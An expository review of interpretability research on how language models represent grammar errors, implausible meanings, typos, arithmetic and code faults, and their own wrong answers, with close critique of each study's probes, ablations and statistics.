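Wang and colleagues, in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a grammar probe without any examples from linguists. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books and damaged each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. For example, "They allowed this country to be credible" became "They allowed to be credible". Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 94% of a sample of the damaged sentences unacceptable. The probe, a logistic regression, learned to tell damaged sentences from originals using the language model's hidden state at the last token.

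Wang and colleagues then tested the probe on errors that linguists had collected or devised, and compared it with string probability, the average log probability of a sentence's tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe's AUROC was 0.79 and string probability's was 0.58 on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The gap was smaller when each correct sentence was compared only with its own faulty version. The probe was right in 88% of pairs and string probability in 75%. The probe had the higher AUROC in all six models and on all three English grammar benchmarks.

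The order reversed for plausibility, with string probability doing substantially better than the probe on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle".

String probability depends on both grammar and meaning. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compares eight models' surprisal on grammatical sentences with their surprisal on ungrammatical, semantically odd and pragmatically odd ones. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that probability is often a more reliable sign of odd meaning than of broken grammar. Their probe seems to measure something other than string probability, because the two correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP. Adding string probability as an input did not consistently improve the probe.

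These results are only half of a double dissociation. They include a signal that responds to grammar more than to plausibility, but none that responds to plausibility and not to grammar. A plausibility probe that fails on grammar would supply the missing half, but string probability can't, because grammar errors and implausible meanings both lower it. A single internal signal for general oddness could also explain the probe's results. Such a signal might respond clearly to "The cats licked itself", which is a definite mistake, and hardly at all to an actor winning a battle, which is merely unusual.

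### Transfer in both directions

Li and Kim tested transfer in both directions, using difference-of-means probes in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Each of their grammar datasets contained one type of error, such as a verb that does not agree with its subject. They also used 26 datasets of sentences that differed in something other than grammar. Six covered the plausibility of events, eleven covered factual truth, and nine used people's ratings of qualities such as how exciting a sentence is or how easy it is to picture.

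They fitted each probe to 1,600 sentences and repeated this with different random samples. A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points.

Probes fitted to one grammar dataset and tested on grammar datasets succeeded in 55.9% of cases. Grammar probes succeeded on the other properties in only 11.2% of cases, and probes for those properties succeeded on grammar in 11.5%. This poor transfer in both directions is consistent with separate signals.

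The 55.9% average includes some very small models. When the probes read the hidden state at the final punctuation mark, the success rate was 7.8% in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and 94.4% in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. A probe could also count as successful without being very accurate. In the five models with the strongest grammar signals, successful probes classified only about two-thirds of English sentences correctly.

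The 11.2% is harder to interpret, because most of the 26 datasets test properties unrelated to plausibility, such as whether a sentence is exciting, which a grammar probe would not be expected to detect. Li and Kim report that the successful transfers were concentrated in a few datasets. If all of them had been in the six plausibility datasets, the success rate there would have been 11.2% × 26 / 6, or about 49%, almost as high as the rate between grammar datasets. The true figure is probably lower, but the average cannot rule out substantial transfer between grammar and plausibility, so the more specific tests matter more.

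In one of these tests, Li and Kim checked whether the probes were measuring string probability by fitting them to ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth of their material and grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth. Probes that relied on probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and should have failed on new sentences. But the largest drop in any model's average accuracy was 3.19 percentage points, and accuracy rose in some models.

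In another test, Li and Kim fitted the probes to plausible sentences and then used them to detect grammar errors in implausible ones. An invented example would be distinguishing "The spoon admires the rain" from "The spoon admire the rain". Average accuracy was only 1.06 percentage points lower than on plausible sentences, and the largest drop in any model was 4.34 points. About 90% of the probes that had succeeded on plausible sentences also succeeded on implausible ones.

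This rules out a detector of general oddness that responds as strongly as it can to any odd sentence, because an implausible sentence would already have set it off. It less clearly rules out one that adds up different kinds of oddness. Suppose correct, plausible sentences score +1, a grammar error lowers the score by 2, and implausibility lowers it by 3. Implausible sentences then score −2 if they are grammatical and −4 if they are not. With the boundary at zero, the probe would call all of them ungrammatical and be right half the time, far worse than Li and Kim found.

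However, Li and Kim subtract the average of all hidden states at the same token before classifying them. If they calculated this average from the implausible sentences alone, it would correspond to a score of −3, and subtracting it would restore the scores of +1 and −1. A single additive signal would then pass the test. The result is strong evidence against such a signal only if the average also included plausible sentences.

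### Removing other properties from the grammar probe

Li and Kim also projected other properties out of the grammar probe. In one version, φ was the average direction for the 26 other datasets. Averaging so many properties could dilute any one of them, so in another version φ was the single direction most similar to θ. As a control, they projected out the average of 26 directions taken from other grammar probes.

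The control reduced the grammar probes to chance, which shows that the procedure can destroy a probe when its direction overlaps enough with the one removed. Removing plausibility, truth and vividness made almost no difference to success or accuracy, except in some of the smaller models. The grammar probes therefore do not mainly measure these properties.

The test cannot rule out overlap. If the cosine of the angle between θ and φ is c, the subtraction leaves √(1 − c²) of θ's length. A cosine of 0.3 is a real overlap, but the subtraction would still leave 95% of θ's length. Plausibility could also occupy several directions, and removing one would leave the rest. Li and Kim conclude that the probes combine grammaticality with a weaker signal of general acceptability.

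### Directions for strange events

If plausibility has its own representation, researchers should be able to find directions for it too. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori and colleagues) looked for them using sentences from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which has 70 openings such as "baking a cake inside", each with five endings.

| Category | Ending |
|---|---|
| probable | an oven |
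| improbable | an airfryer |
| impossible | a freezer |
| inconceivable | a sigh |
| ungrammatical | grasp |

An impossible event breaks the laws of nature but could happen in a story. An inconceivable one makes no sense in any world.

Surprisal places all five categories on a single scale. In every neural model that Hu and colleagues tested, average surprisal rose in the order of the table. But people can tell some of the categories apart without relying on how likely the events seem. One group of participants rated impossible and inconceivable events almost equally unlikely, at 5.0 and 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. Another group, asked to sort the events into categories, called 63% of the impossible events impossible and 83% of the inconceivable ones nonsense.

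Lepori and colleagues used the four grammatical categories. For each pair, such as probable and impossible, they subtracted one sentence's hidden state at the full stop from its partner's and averaged the differences over all the openings. This gives the same direction as subtracting one category's average from the other's. They chose the best layer for each pair by testing on held-out sentences.

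They then tried the directions on three other datasets, whose sentences were strange for different reasons. Some described biological impossibilities, such as being born with wings, and others reversed the usual roles, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions distinguished each pair of categories at least as well as string probability did, and sometimes much better. String probability did especially badly when the stranger sentence contained related words, such as one in which a microscope, rather than a traveller, funds scientific research. In smaller models the results were mixed, and string probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones.

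The directions came to separate types of events in the same order across layers, during training, and from smaller to larger models. They first separated inconceivable events from all the others, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Obvious differences emerged before subtle ones, as they did across the layers at which grammar and meaning errors become detectable.

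These directions do not all seem to be roughly parallel, as they should be if the models had only one scale of strangeness. The direction from probable to improbable correlated mainly with people's ratings of how likely an event was, while the direction from impossible to inconceivable correlated with how easy a sentence was to picture. Lepori and colleagues also used three of the directions to predict how people had sorted Hu and colleagues' events, and leaving out any one made the predictions worse. This result is weaker evidence, because three noisy measurements of a single quantity can also predict better than two.

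They also have preliminary evidence that the directions affect what a model writes. They added a direction, multiplied by 5, to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B as it completed "Someone fed the child with a". Without the added direction, the model suggested a spoon or a bottle of milk. The direction for improbable events produced pizza, the one for impossible events a video game, and the one for inconceivable events a smile.

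Some completions did not match the steering. Llama-3.2-3B, steered towards inconceivable sentences, still wrote about someone hitting a ball with a bat. On average, the unsteered model's surprisal at the new completions rose from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, as expected if steering works. But Lepori and colleagues compared steering only with no steering, not with adding a random direction of the same length. The average states of probable and inconceivable sentences may lie further apart than those of probable and improbable ones. If so, multiplying each difference by 5 would also disturb the model more in the inconceivable case, which would tend to make its text more surprising.

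### How coarse the split is

There is good evidence for a coarse split between grammar and plausibility. A probe trained on damaged sentences responds more to grammar than to plausibility, and probes for grammar still work on implausible sentences and are barely affected when other properties are removed. Each test has a different weakness, but a single signal for general oddness would not easily explain all the results. The plausibility side has been tested less. Lepori and colleagues found good directions for strange events but did not report how well those directions classify ungrammatical sentences. Li and Kim's low rate of transfer to grammar is the best evidence on that question, though the rate also covers truth, vividness and other properties.

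Different kinds of grammar error are represented much less separately. Li and Kim found that in the larger models, probes for one kind of error usually work on very different kinds. Excluding tests of probes on their own kind of error lowered the average success rate, measured at the end of the sentence, by only 2.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on the specific errors in BLiMP distinguished randomly damaged sentences from the originals with an AUROC of at least 0.97, although such damage is easy to detect.

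A model can represent two kinds of error differently even if they share a signal. Suppose each kind of error adds a shared vector s and a vector of its own to the hidden state, so that agreement errors add s + d₁ and pronoun errors add s + d₂. If all three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a probe in the direction s + d₁ responds to an agreement error with a strength of 2 and to a pronoun error with a strength of 1. The probe therefore transfers to pronoun errors, but more weakly, and another probe could use d₁ and d₂ to tell the errors apart.

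Li and Kim found that probes were more accurate on the kind of error they were trained on than on other kinds. This advantage averaged 14 percentage points at the word where the error becomes clear and 6.6 points at the end of the sentence. The model may represent the particular error most distinctly where it occurs and keep a more general error signal afterwards. Sentences with the same kind of error also tend to share words and structure, which could explain some of the advantage, though it remained after statistical corrections for similarity.

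In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified the individual units in seven models that respond most strongly to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Agreement between subject and verb, between a pronoun and the noun it refers to, and between a word like "these" and its noun all relied on overlapping units. The same was true in Russian and Chinese. The units also contributed to the models' performance. A model may therefore have a signal for agreement in general, which would be broader than a signal for a single rule but narrower than one for all grammar errors.

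Researchers also draw the line between grammar and plausibility in different places. In BLiMP, a sentence is ungrammatical if an inanimate noun takes a role that requires a living one. By that standard, the sentence about eggs that would only eat toast and jam contains a grammar error. Lepori and colleagues would call a similar sentence inconceivable. Two of the 40 BLiMP datasets in Li and Kim's transfer tests contain this kind of error, so a little of the overlap between grammar and other properties may come from how the sentences were labeled.

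### Errors or ordinary properties of sentences

A model could separate grammar errors from implausible meanings without a signal for either. It has to represent the structure and meaning of every sentence, including correct ones. If it represents the two separately, an odd structure will affect its representations differently from an odd meaning.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found such a separation in the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They isolated a sentence's structure by averaging the hidden states of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars" have the same sequence but different meanings, so averaging many such sentences mostly leaves the structure. They isolated a sentence's meaning by averaging the hidden states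 of its translations into six languages.

They then removed each average from the original hidden state by projection and tried two tasks, which were identifying the sequence of parts of speech and finding the sentence's paraphrase among the three closest candidates. The table gives the share of correct answers at the best layer.

| Removed | Structure identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
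| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its own structure | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Its own meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Another sentence's structure | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Another sentence's meaning | 0.85 | 0.83 |

This is close to a full double dissociation, although the effect on meaning was much smaller than the effect on structure. Structure and meaning looked less independent when Acevedo and colleagues compared which sentences were each other's nearest neighbours. On this measure, removing the structure also made paraphrases less similar, especially in the middle layers. They suggest that structure, such as which noun comes before the verb, carries some of the meaning.

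Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found similar evidence in much smaller models, with between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They tried to divide hidden states into one part for structure, one for meaning and a remainder. Sorting individual neurons into these parts worked poorly because many neurons carried both kinds of information, but combining neurons into new directions worked much better. In one model, the meaning part then matched sentences by structure only about 6% as often as the structure part did. The structure part was less pure, and matched sentences by meaning about a third as often as the meaning part did. Saha and colleagues tested the separation by searching for similar sentences and did not check how removing either part affects the model's behaviour.

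Both studies used only ordinary sentences, so neither examined a signal for errors. They help explain why a grammar probe might ignore implausibility. But a representation of structure alone does not explain how the probe recognises an agreement error, which requires comparing the noun with the verb. The transfer from agreement errors to quite different errors also suggests that the probes measure something more abstract than particular words or structures.

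That abstract property may be something other than ungrammaticality, such as how hard the sentence is to process or how well it fits familiar patterns. Li and Kim's test with improbable but correct sentences makes it unlikely that the probes simply detect rare text. It doesn't rule out difficulty, because a sentence can be improbable due to its vocabulary and still have an easy structure. A better test would use correct sentences that are hard to follow, such as "The broker persuaded to sell the stock was tall", which evokes a P600 in readers. If the probes classified such sentences as errors, that would suggest they detect difficulty rather than broken rules.

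The direction that separates inconceivable events from impossible ones might simply measure how concrete the last noun is. The inconceivable endings by Hu and colleagues are abstract or non-physical, such as "a sigh" or "yesterday", while the impossible ones are mostly visible things, such as "a freezer". This would explain why the direction correlates with how easily people can picture a sentence and how much the sentence makes them think of physical objects. But the directions in the larger models also distinguished "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words, so the direction from probable to inconceivable must reflect more than the concreteness of the words.

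The sentences from Hu and colleagues would suit a fuller test, because their ungrammatical endings complete the same openings as the strange ones. Lepori and colleagues and Li and Kim both left out the ungrammatical endings. If the signals are separate, a grammar probe should classify "baking a cake inside grasp" as ungrammatical and "baking a cake inside a sigh" as grammatical, while a probe for impossible events should respond more strongly to the freezer ending than to "grasp". The test would still need to control separately for how concrete the nouns are, and its ungrammatical endings would need to include other errors besides words of the wrong category.

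## Whether models use dedicated detectors for errors in text

A probe can read grammaticality from a model's hidden states, but that doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from an earlier step of the computation.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found information of this kind in BERT. They trained a probe to read a property from the last hidden states, removed the probe's direction, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still recover the words in a sentence. BERT normally recovered about 94% of them, because the words were visible to it.

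One property was whether a word begins a phrase. A probe could identify this with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information barely changed the share of words BERT recovered, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 61.9%. BERT's final step therefore used parts of speech but not the beginnings of phrases, although earlier layers may have used both.

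As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. For parts of speech, this lowered accuracy only to 89.7%. They had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions to eliminate the grammatical relations between words, which lowered accuracy to 7%. But removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so most of the drop had little to do with grammatical relations.

A dedicated error detector would be a part of the model that becomes active at errors and makes the model treat the text as faulty. If that part were removed, the model should tolerate errors better and process correct text as before.

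### A search for detectors of grammar errors

Hardy and Padó looked for such detectors in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* They used six models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters, minimal pairs from BLiMP covering 13 grammatical phenomena, and sparse autoencoders at four depths in each model. They gave every autoencoder feature a score:

Φ = average activation in ungrammatical sentences − average activation in grammatical sentences

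The averages cover every token, not only the one where the error occurs. The features with the highest scores became the candidate detectors, 15 of them in GPT-2. Hardy and Padó then set the candidates to zero and measured how the log probability of each sentence changed. As a control, they did the same with equally many randomly chosen features. A set of real detectors should meet three criteria:

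- Removing it makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and significantly more so than removing random features does.
- Removing it changes the log probability of grammatical sentences by less than 0.05 on average, and the change does not differ significantly from the control.
- Removing it helps ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each criterion at one or more of the four depths. The last column includes only phenomena that met all three criteria at the same depth.

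| Model | Helps ungrammatical sentences | Leaves grammatical ones alone | Helps ungrammatical ones more | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon, 59 met the first criterion and only one met all three. The candidates clearly affected ungrammatical sentences but usually affected grammatical ones too.

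The results for agreement between a noun and a word like "these" in GPT-2 show how the criteria work in practice.

| Average log probability | Candidates removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Change for ungrammatical sentences | +0.185 | +0.025 |
| Change for grammatical sentences | +0.046 | +0.018 |
| Ungrammatical minus grammatical, after removal | −0.521 | −0.653 |

Removing the candidates made a typical ungrammatical sentence about 20% more probable and a grammatical one about 5% more probable. This result meets the first criterion but fails the second because the change for grammatical sentences (0.046), though below the limit, differed significantly from the control.

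It also fails the third criterion, even though removal helped the ungrammatical sentences by 0.139 more than the grammatical ones. Hardy and Padó require the last row of the table to be positive, and that row compares the sentences after removal, not the changes. The other numbers imply that GPT-2 preferred the grammatical sentences by 0.66 before removal and by 0.52 afterwards, so removal would have had to reverse that preference to meet the criterion.

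Conversely, with words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar context, GPT-2 favoured the ungrammatical sentences by an average of 3.82 before anything was removed, so the third measure was positive almost regardless of what removal did.

Comparing the changes themselves gives a milder result. In GPT-2, removing the candidates helped ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones for 12 of the 13 phenomena, although the difference was as small as 0.006 for one of them. For 10 phenomena, removal also changed the results for grammatical sentences by more than 0.05, so most of the candidates were not specific to errors.

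The other three phenomena failed the second criterion only on the statistical test. For irregular verb forms, one of the three, removing the candidates changed grammatical sentences by 0.016, compared with 0.029 for removing random features. The candidates failed because their effect differed significantly from the control's, even though it was smaller. The test can also be too lenient, because a real change may not reach significance, especially at the very strict threshold of p < 0.00025.

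### Why the search may have failed

The simplest explanation is that these models have no dedicated detectors of grammar errors and don't need them to prefer grammatical sentences. After "The cats licked", a model can give "themselves" a higher probability than "itself" just by predicting the next word well. It computes both probabilities before it reads either word, so a detector that responds to "itself" can't lower that word's probability. The detector can affect only the predictions that follow, which here means the full stop.

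Sentence probability is therefore also a poor test of whether a model has an error detector. A model could register the error at "itself" but use that information only when a user asks it to proofread, a possibility Hardy and Padó did not test.

They suggest three other explanations. One is that their score may select the wrong features. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and one feature is active only at the error, with a strength of 5. Its score, averaged over the sentence, is 0.5. Another feature has a strength of 20 at every token of the grammatical sentence and 20.6 at every token of the ungrammatical one. Its score is 0.6, so it ranks higher, although it mostly represents something both sentences share. Removing it would probably affect both.

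The autoencoder may also fail to learn a separate feature for the error signal. It could split the signal among many features for particular mistakes, or a more specific feature could absorb it. For example, a feature for the word "itself" might also carry the information that "itself" is wrong in a given sentence. Removing that feature would then also disturb correct uses of the word. Hardy and Padó favour an explanation like this for the effects on grammatical sentences, because those effects usually remained when they removed only the highest-scoring feature.

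Finally, the signal may be spread over several layers, so that removing part of it from one layer leaves enough elsewhere. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a signal spread across many units within a single layer of a specially designed language model. One of these units distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Removing that unit's output hardly changed the model's predictions, but removing the whole direction to which the units contribute harmed predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction. This signal is unrelated to errors, but a grammar signal could be redundant in the same way.

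The grammar directions that Li and Kim could read in all 25 of their models combine information from the whole hidden state. Removing such a direction at several layers at once while a model runs would test for a spread-out signal better than removing 15 features.

These results don't show whether models have detectors for errors of meaning, because Hardy and Padó did not test semantic anomalies. Their closest test used sentences in which a noun is the wrong sort of thing for its verb. They count these as a thirteenth phenomenon, though *BLiMP* (2019) lists 12. In GPT-2, removing the candidates raised the log probability of such sentences by 0.43 and of their correct versions by 0.22, which is similar to the results for grammar.

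### Units for agreement and for typing errors

Some studies ablate individual units of a model rather than autoencoder features. Kryvosheieva and colleagues set to zero the 1% of units that responded most to a type of grammar error. The models' accuracy at preferring the correct sentence of a pair fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, ranging from 0.8 in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model. Zeroing random units lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points.

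No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 types of error in any model. Hardy and Padó likewise found that no feature served every phenomenon. The main overlap was between different kinds of agreement, which shared 15% to 23% of their selected units. Agreement shared only 6% to 8% with other areas of grammar. The overlap expected by chance is about 1%.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. This is slightly less than the overlap between kinds of agreement, which the researchers take as evidence that the agreement units mainly concern grammar. But it is also about twice the overlap between agreement and other areas of grammar, so some of the "agreement" units may respond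 to any word that doesn't fit, whatever the reason.

The ablations do not settle whether models use dedicated error detectors, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed the units for each type of error and tested the models only on that type. Showing a double dissociation would also require testing them on other types.

Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) ran a crossed test in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, though with kinds of rule rather than kinds of error. They gave models ten labelled examples, then had them classify a new sentence by whether it followed the same rule. Some rules came from ordinary English, Italian or Japanese grammar. For example, "a woman reads chapter a" breaks an English rule. Other rules depended only on word position, such as putting "doesn't" fifth, which makes "a woman reads a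 doesn't chapter" correct.

Ablating the units most important for one kind of rule, either ordinary grammar or positional rules, impaired judgements about that kind more than judgements about the other. This is good evidence that models use partly separate mechanisms for the two. It is weaker evidence for dedicated error detectors, because a model that cannot apply a rule will also fail to notice when a sentence breaks it. Both kinds of rule concern form, so the experiment does not test whether models handle grammar separately from meaning.

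Another test uses spelling mistakes. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word. For "a young swan", the answer is "cygnet". They then inserted random characters into the definitions, as in "a youneg swan".

A typo often changes how a model splits a word into tokens. "Young" is normally one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". Tsuji and colleagues therefore added a control in which the word was spelled correctly but split into the same number of tokens as the typo, such as "y" and "oung". They selected the 0.5% of neurons that were most active for typos compared with both the normal and the split versions.

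If these neurons only handled typing errors, removing them should leave the clean definitions alone. The table shows the models' accuracy in three cases.

| Model | Clean, before and after removal | Misspelled, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 1.00, 0.84 | 0.86, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 1.00, 0.96 | 0.95, 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 1.00, 0.93 | 0.96, 0.85 |

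Removing the selected neurons lowered accuracy at least as much on clean definitions as on misspelled ones in seven of the ten models tested. The other three were all Qwen models, in which the neurons seem somewhat more specialised. Removing random neurons usually lowered accuracy much less, so the selected neurons do matter, but mostly for reading in general.

Tsuji and colleagues also looked for attention heads that handle typing errors. An attention head is one of the parallel parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Removing the selected heads from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model lowered its accuracy on clean definitions to 0.69, but removing random heads lowered it to 0.35, so the selected heads were less important than average. The selection method also can't distinguish parts that repair a misspelling from parts that the misspelling disrupts.

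### Checks on arithmetic

The clearest evidence that a model uses an error detector comes from arithmetic. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether written solutions were valid. A typical faulty solution was "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." They traced the models' verdicts to a small set of connections, many involving "consistency heads", which are attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the two results.

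If the models rely on this comparison, they should miss an error that appears in both the equation and the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," and they did. One Qwen 2.5 model correctly judged both this kind of solution and its error-free counterpart in only 12% of pairs. Bertolazzi and colleagues then replaced the activity of six consistency heads with their activity on a problem where the two numbers differed. This replacement largely controlled whether the model flagged the error.

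All the models could work out that 5 + 8 is 13, but a probe could read the correct result only in the higher layers, after the comparison had happened. Adding layer 22's hidden state to layer 1, which the model can't do by itself, raised the Qwen model's accuracy on the repeated errors by about 81 points.

The consistency heads detect that two numbers differ, but not that a sum is wrong. They do little to identify which number is wrong. In the Qwen model, 49 connections reproduced about 80% of its normal behaviour, whether the error was in the sum or in the final answer.

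### Errors in computer code

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported a more specific signal in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. One autoencoder feature activated on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on "turn rihgt" in ordinary English. It also activated on other faults in code, such as division by zero.

When Templeton and colleagues made the feature very active while the model processed correct code, the model produced an error message. When they made it strongly negative while the model processed faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. These are the effects one would expect from a detector of coding errors, but they come from a few examples, and the researchers suspect that many other features represent errors in code. They did not measure how often the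 interventions worked or whether suppressing the feature harmed the processing of correct code.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) later reported a feature that predicts faulty code. They gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 short programming problems and tested whether its solutions worked. They read the autoencoder features at the last token of the problem, before the model had written any code. The feature therefore can't be responding to an error in the code, though it might reflect how hard the problem is.

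They describe the feature as a reliable alarm because its F1 score was 0.821. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are right, with recall *R*, the share of faulty programs that set off the alarm:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The feature had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so 70.1% of its programs were faulty. A detector that flagged every program as faulty would have a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824, slightly higher than the feature's F1.

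With 1,000 problems in these proportions, the feature would flag about 690 of the 701 faulty programs, but also about 292 of the 299 working ones. The AUROC is more informative because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. At about 0.6, it is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the feature contains a little information about failure, but too little for a useful alarm.

Tahimic and Cheng also found a feature that predicts working code, with an F1 of 0.504. They conclude that the model represents errors better than correctness. However, always predicting success would give an F1 of 0.460, so this feature beats its baseline, while the error feature does not. The error feature has the higher F1 mainly because most programs failed.

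For their causal tests, they chose two other features, one more often active before faulty programs and one more often active before working ones. Removing the direction associated with faulty programs corrected 2.2% of them, while removing a control direction corrected 5.5%. Removing the direction associated with working programs broke 83.6% of them, compared with 19.0% for the control. But the model often wrote only comments or nothing, so this direction seems necessary for writing any code.

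## Whether models register their own wrong answers

People who press a wrong key in a hurry still have evidence left to process, which can reveal the mistake. A language model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia has usually written the word to which it assigned the highest probability, and it receives no new information about Australia afterwards. To register the mistake, the model has to evaluate the finished answer differently from how it chose it.

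### First-order and second-order confidence

In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) work out when a decision-maker can recognise its own errors. Suppose a person has to judge whether dots on a screen are moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The evidence X that reaches the person is d plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the person answers "right" whenever X is above zero. If both directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

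P(right | X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X/σ²))

First-order confidence uses the same X as the decision. When the person answers "right", X is positive and the probability that "right" is correct is above 0.5. The same holds in reverse for "left". The person can therefore be unsure, but can never conclude that the other answer is more likely.

Evidence that arrives after the decision changes this. With σ = 1 and X = 0.2, the person answers "right" with confidence 0.60. If a second, equally reliable sample of −1 then arrives, the total becomes −0.8 and confidence in "right" falls to 0.17, so the person recognises an error.

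Second-order confidence combines the answer itself with a second sample of evidence, partly independent of the one that produced the answer, much as one person might judge another's answer. It detects more errors when the second sample is more accurate or less similar to the first. First-order confidence is the special case in which the two samples are identical.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, apply this distinction to language models that always write the most probable next token. They argue that if token probability were such a model's only source of confidence, the model would always be most confident in the answer it chose and could never judge that answer wrong.

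The argument is slightly too strong for questions with many possible answers. A model might give Sydney a probability of 0.3 and each of several other cities less. The model could compute from these numbers alone that Sydney is probably wrong, but not that any other city is a better answer. Choosing token by token can also miss the most probable answer. If "New" has a probability of 0.4 and "York" follows it half the time, "New York" has a probability of only 0.2, but the model still writes it instead of "Boston", which has a probability of 0.3. Only experiments can show whether models have a second evaluation.

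### Answering, checking and correcting

Kumaran and colleagues put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. The model first gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, they asked it for the correct answer.

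The model's first answer was right for 75.5% of the questions. It endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. At these rates, in a thousand answers it would reject about 78 of the 245 wrong ones and 15 of the 755 right ones. Its rejections are therefore usually correct, but it endorses most of its wrong answers.

The table gives the AUROCs of three ways of predicting the outcome. The hidden state comes from layer 30 of 62, at the line break right after the answer.

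| Predictor | Whether the answer is right | Which wrong answers the model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.76 | 0.481 |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.737 |
| Hidden state at the line break | – | 0.958 |

Token probability predicts whether an answer is right about as well as stated confidence does, but it is unrelated to which wrong answers the model rejects. If the model judged answers by their token probability, it would mostly reject the improbable ones, so its verdict must depend on something else. An appendix gives slightly different figures for the last column, 0.530 for token probability and 0.703 for stated confidence, which support the same conclusion.

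The 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts what the model will say about an answer. Every answer in that column is wrong, so the figure does not show that the hidden state can separate wrong answers from right ones. Across all the questions, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the model's verdict but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

Gemma processes text from left to right, so the evaluation in its hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the instruction to check the answer, which comes later. The comparison with stated confidence is less informative than this timing, because a probe trained on 5,376 numbers should predict the verdict better than a single ten-level rating.

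The model's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after it checked its answers. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this gain to the second evaluation, but the final answers were usually longer than the first ones and often contained reasoning, which the first prompt had forbidden. The reasoning could account for some of the improvement.

### Whether it matters who wrote the answer

In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions, and the prompt labelled each one "the candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible wrong answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated field, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. This difference could arise without any bias towards its own answers, because the wrong answers a model gives are the ones it finds plausible.

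A probe trained on Gemma's own answers also predicted Gemma's verdicts on the clearly wrong answers from GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.84. The signal therefore seems to measure how well an answer fits a question, whoever wrote the answer. That makes it closer to a detector of false text than to a monitor of the model's own performance.

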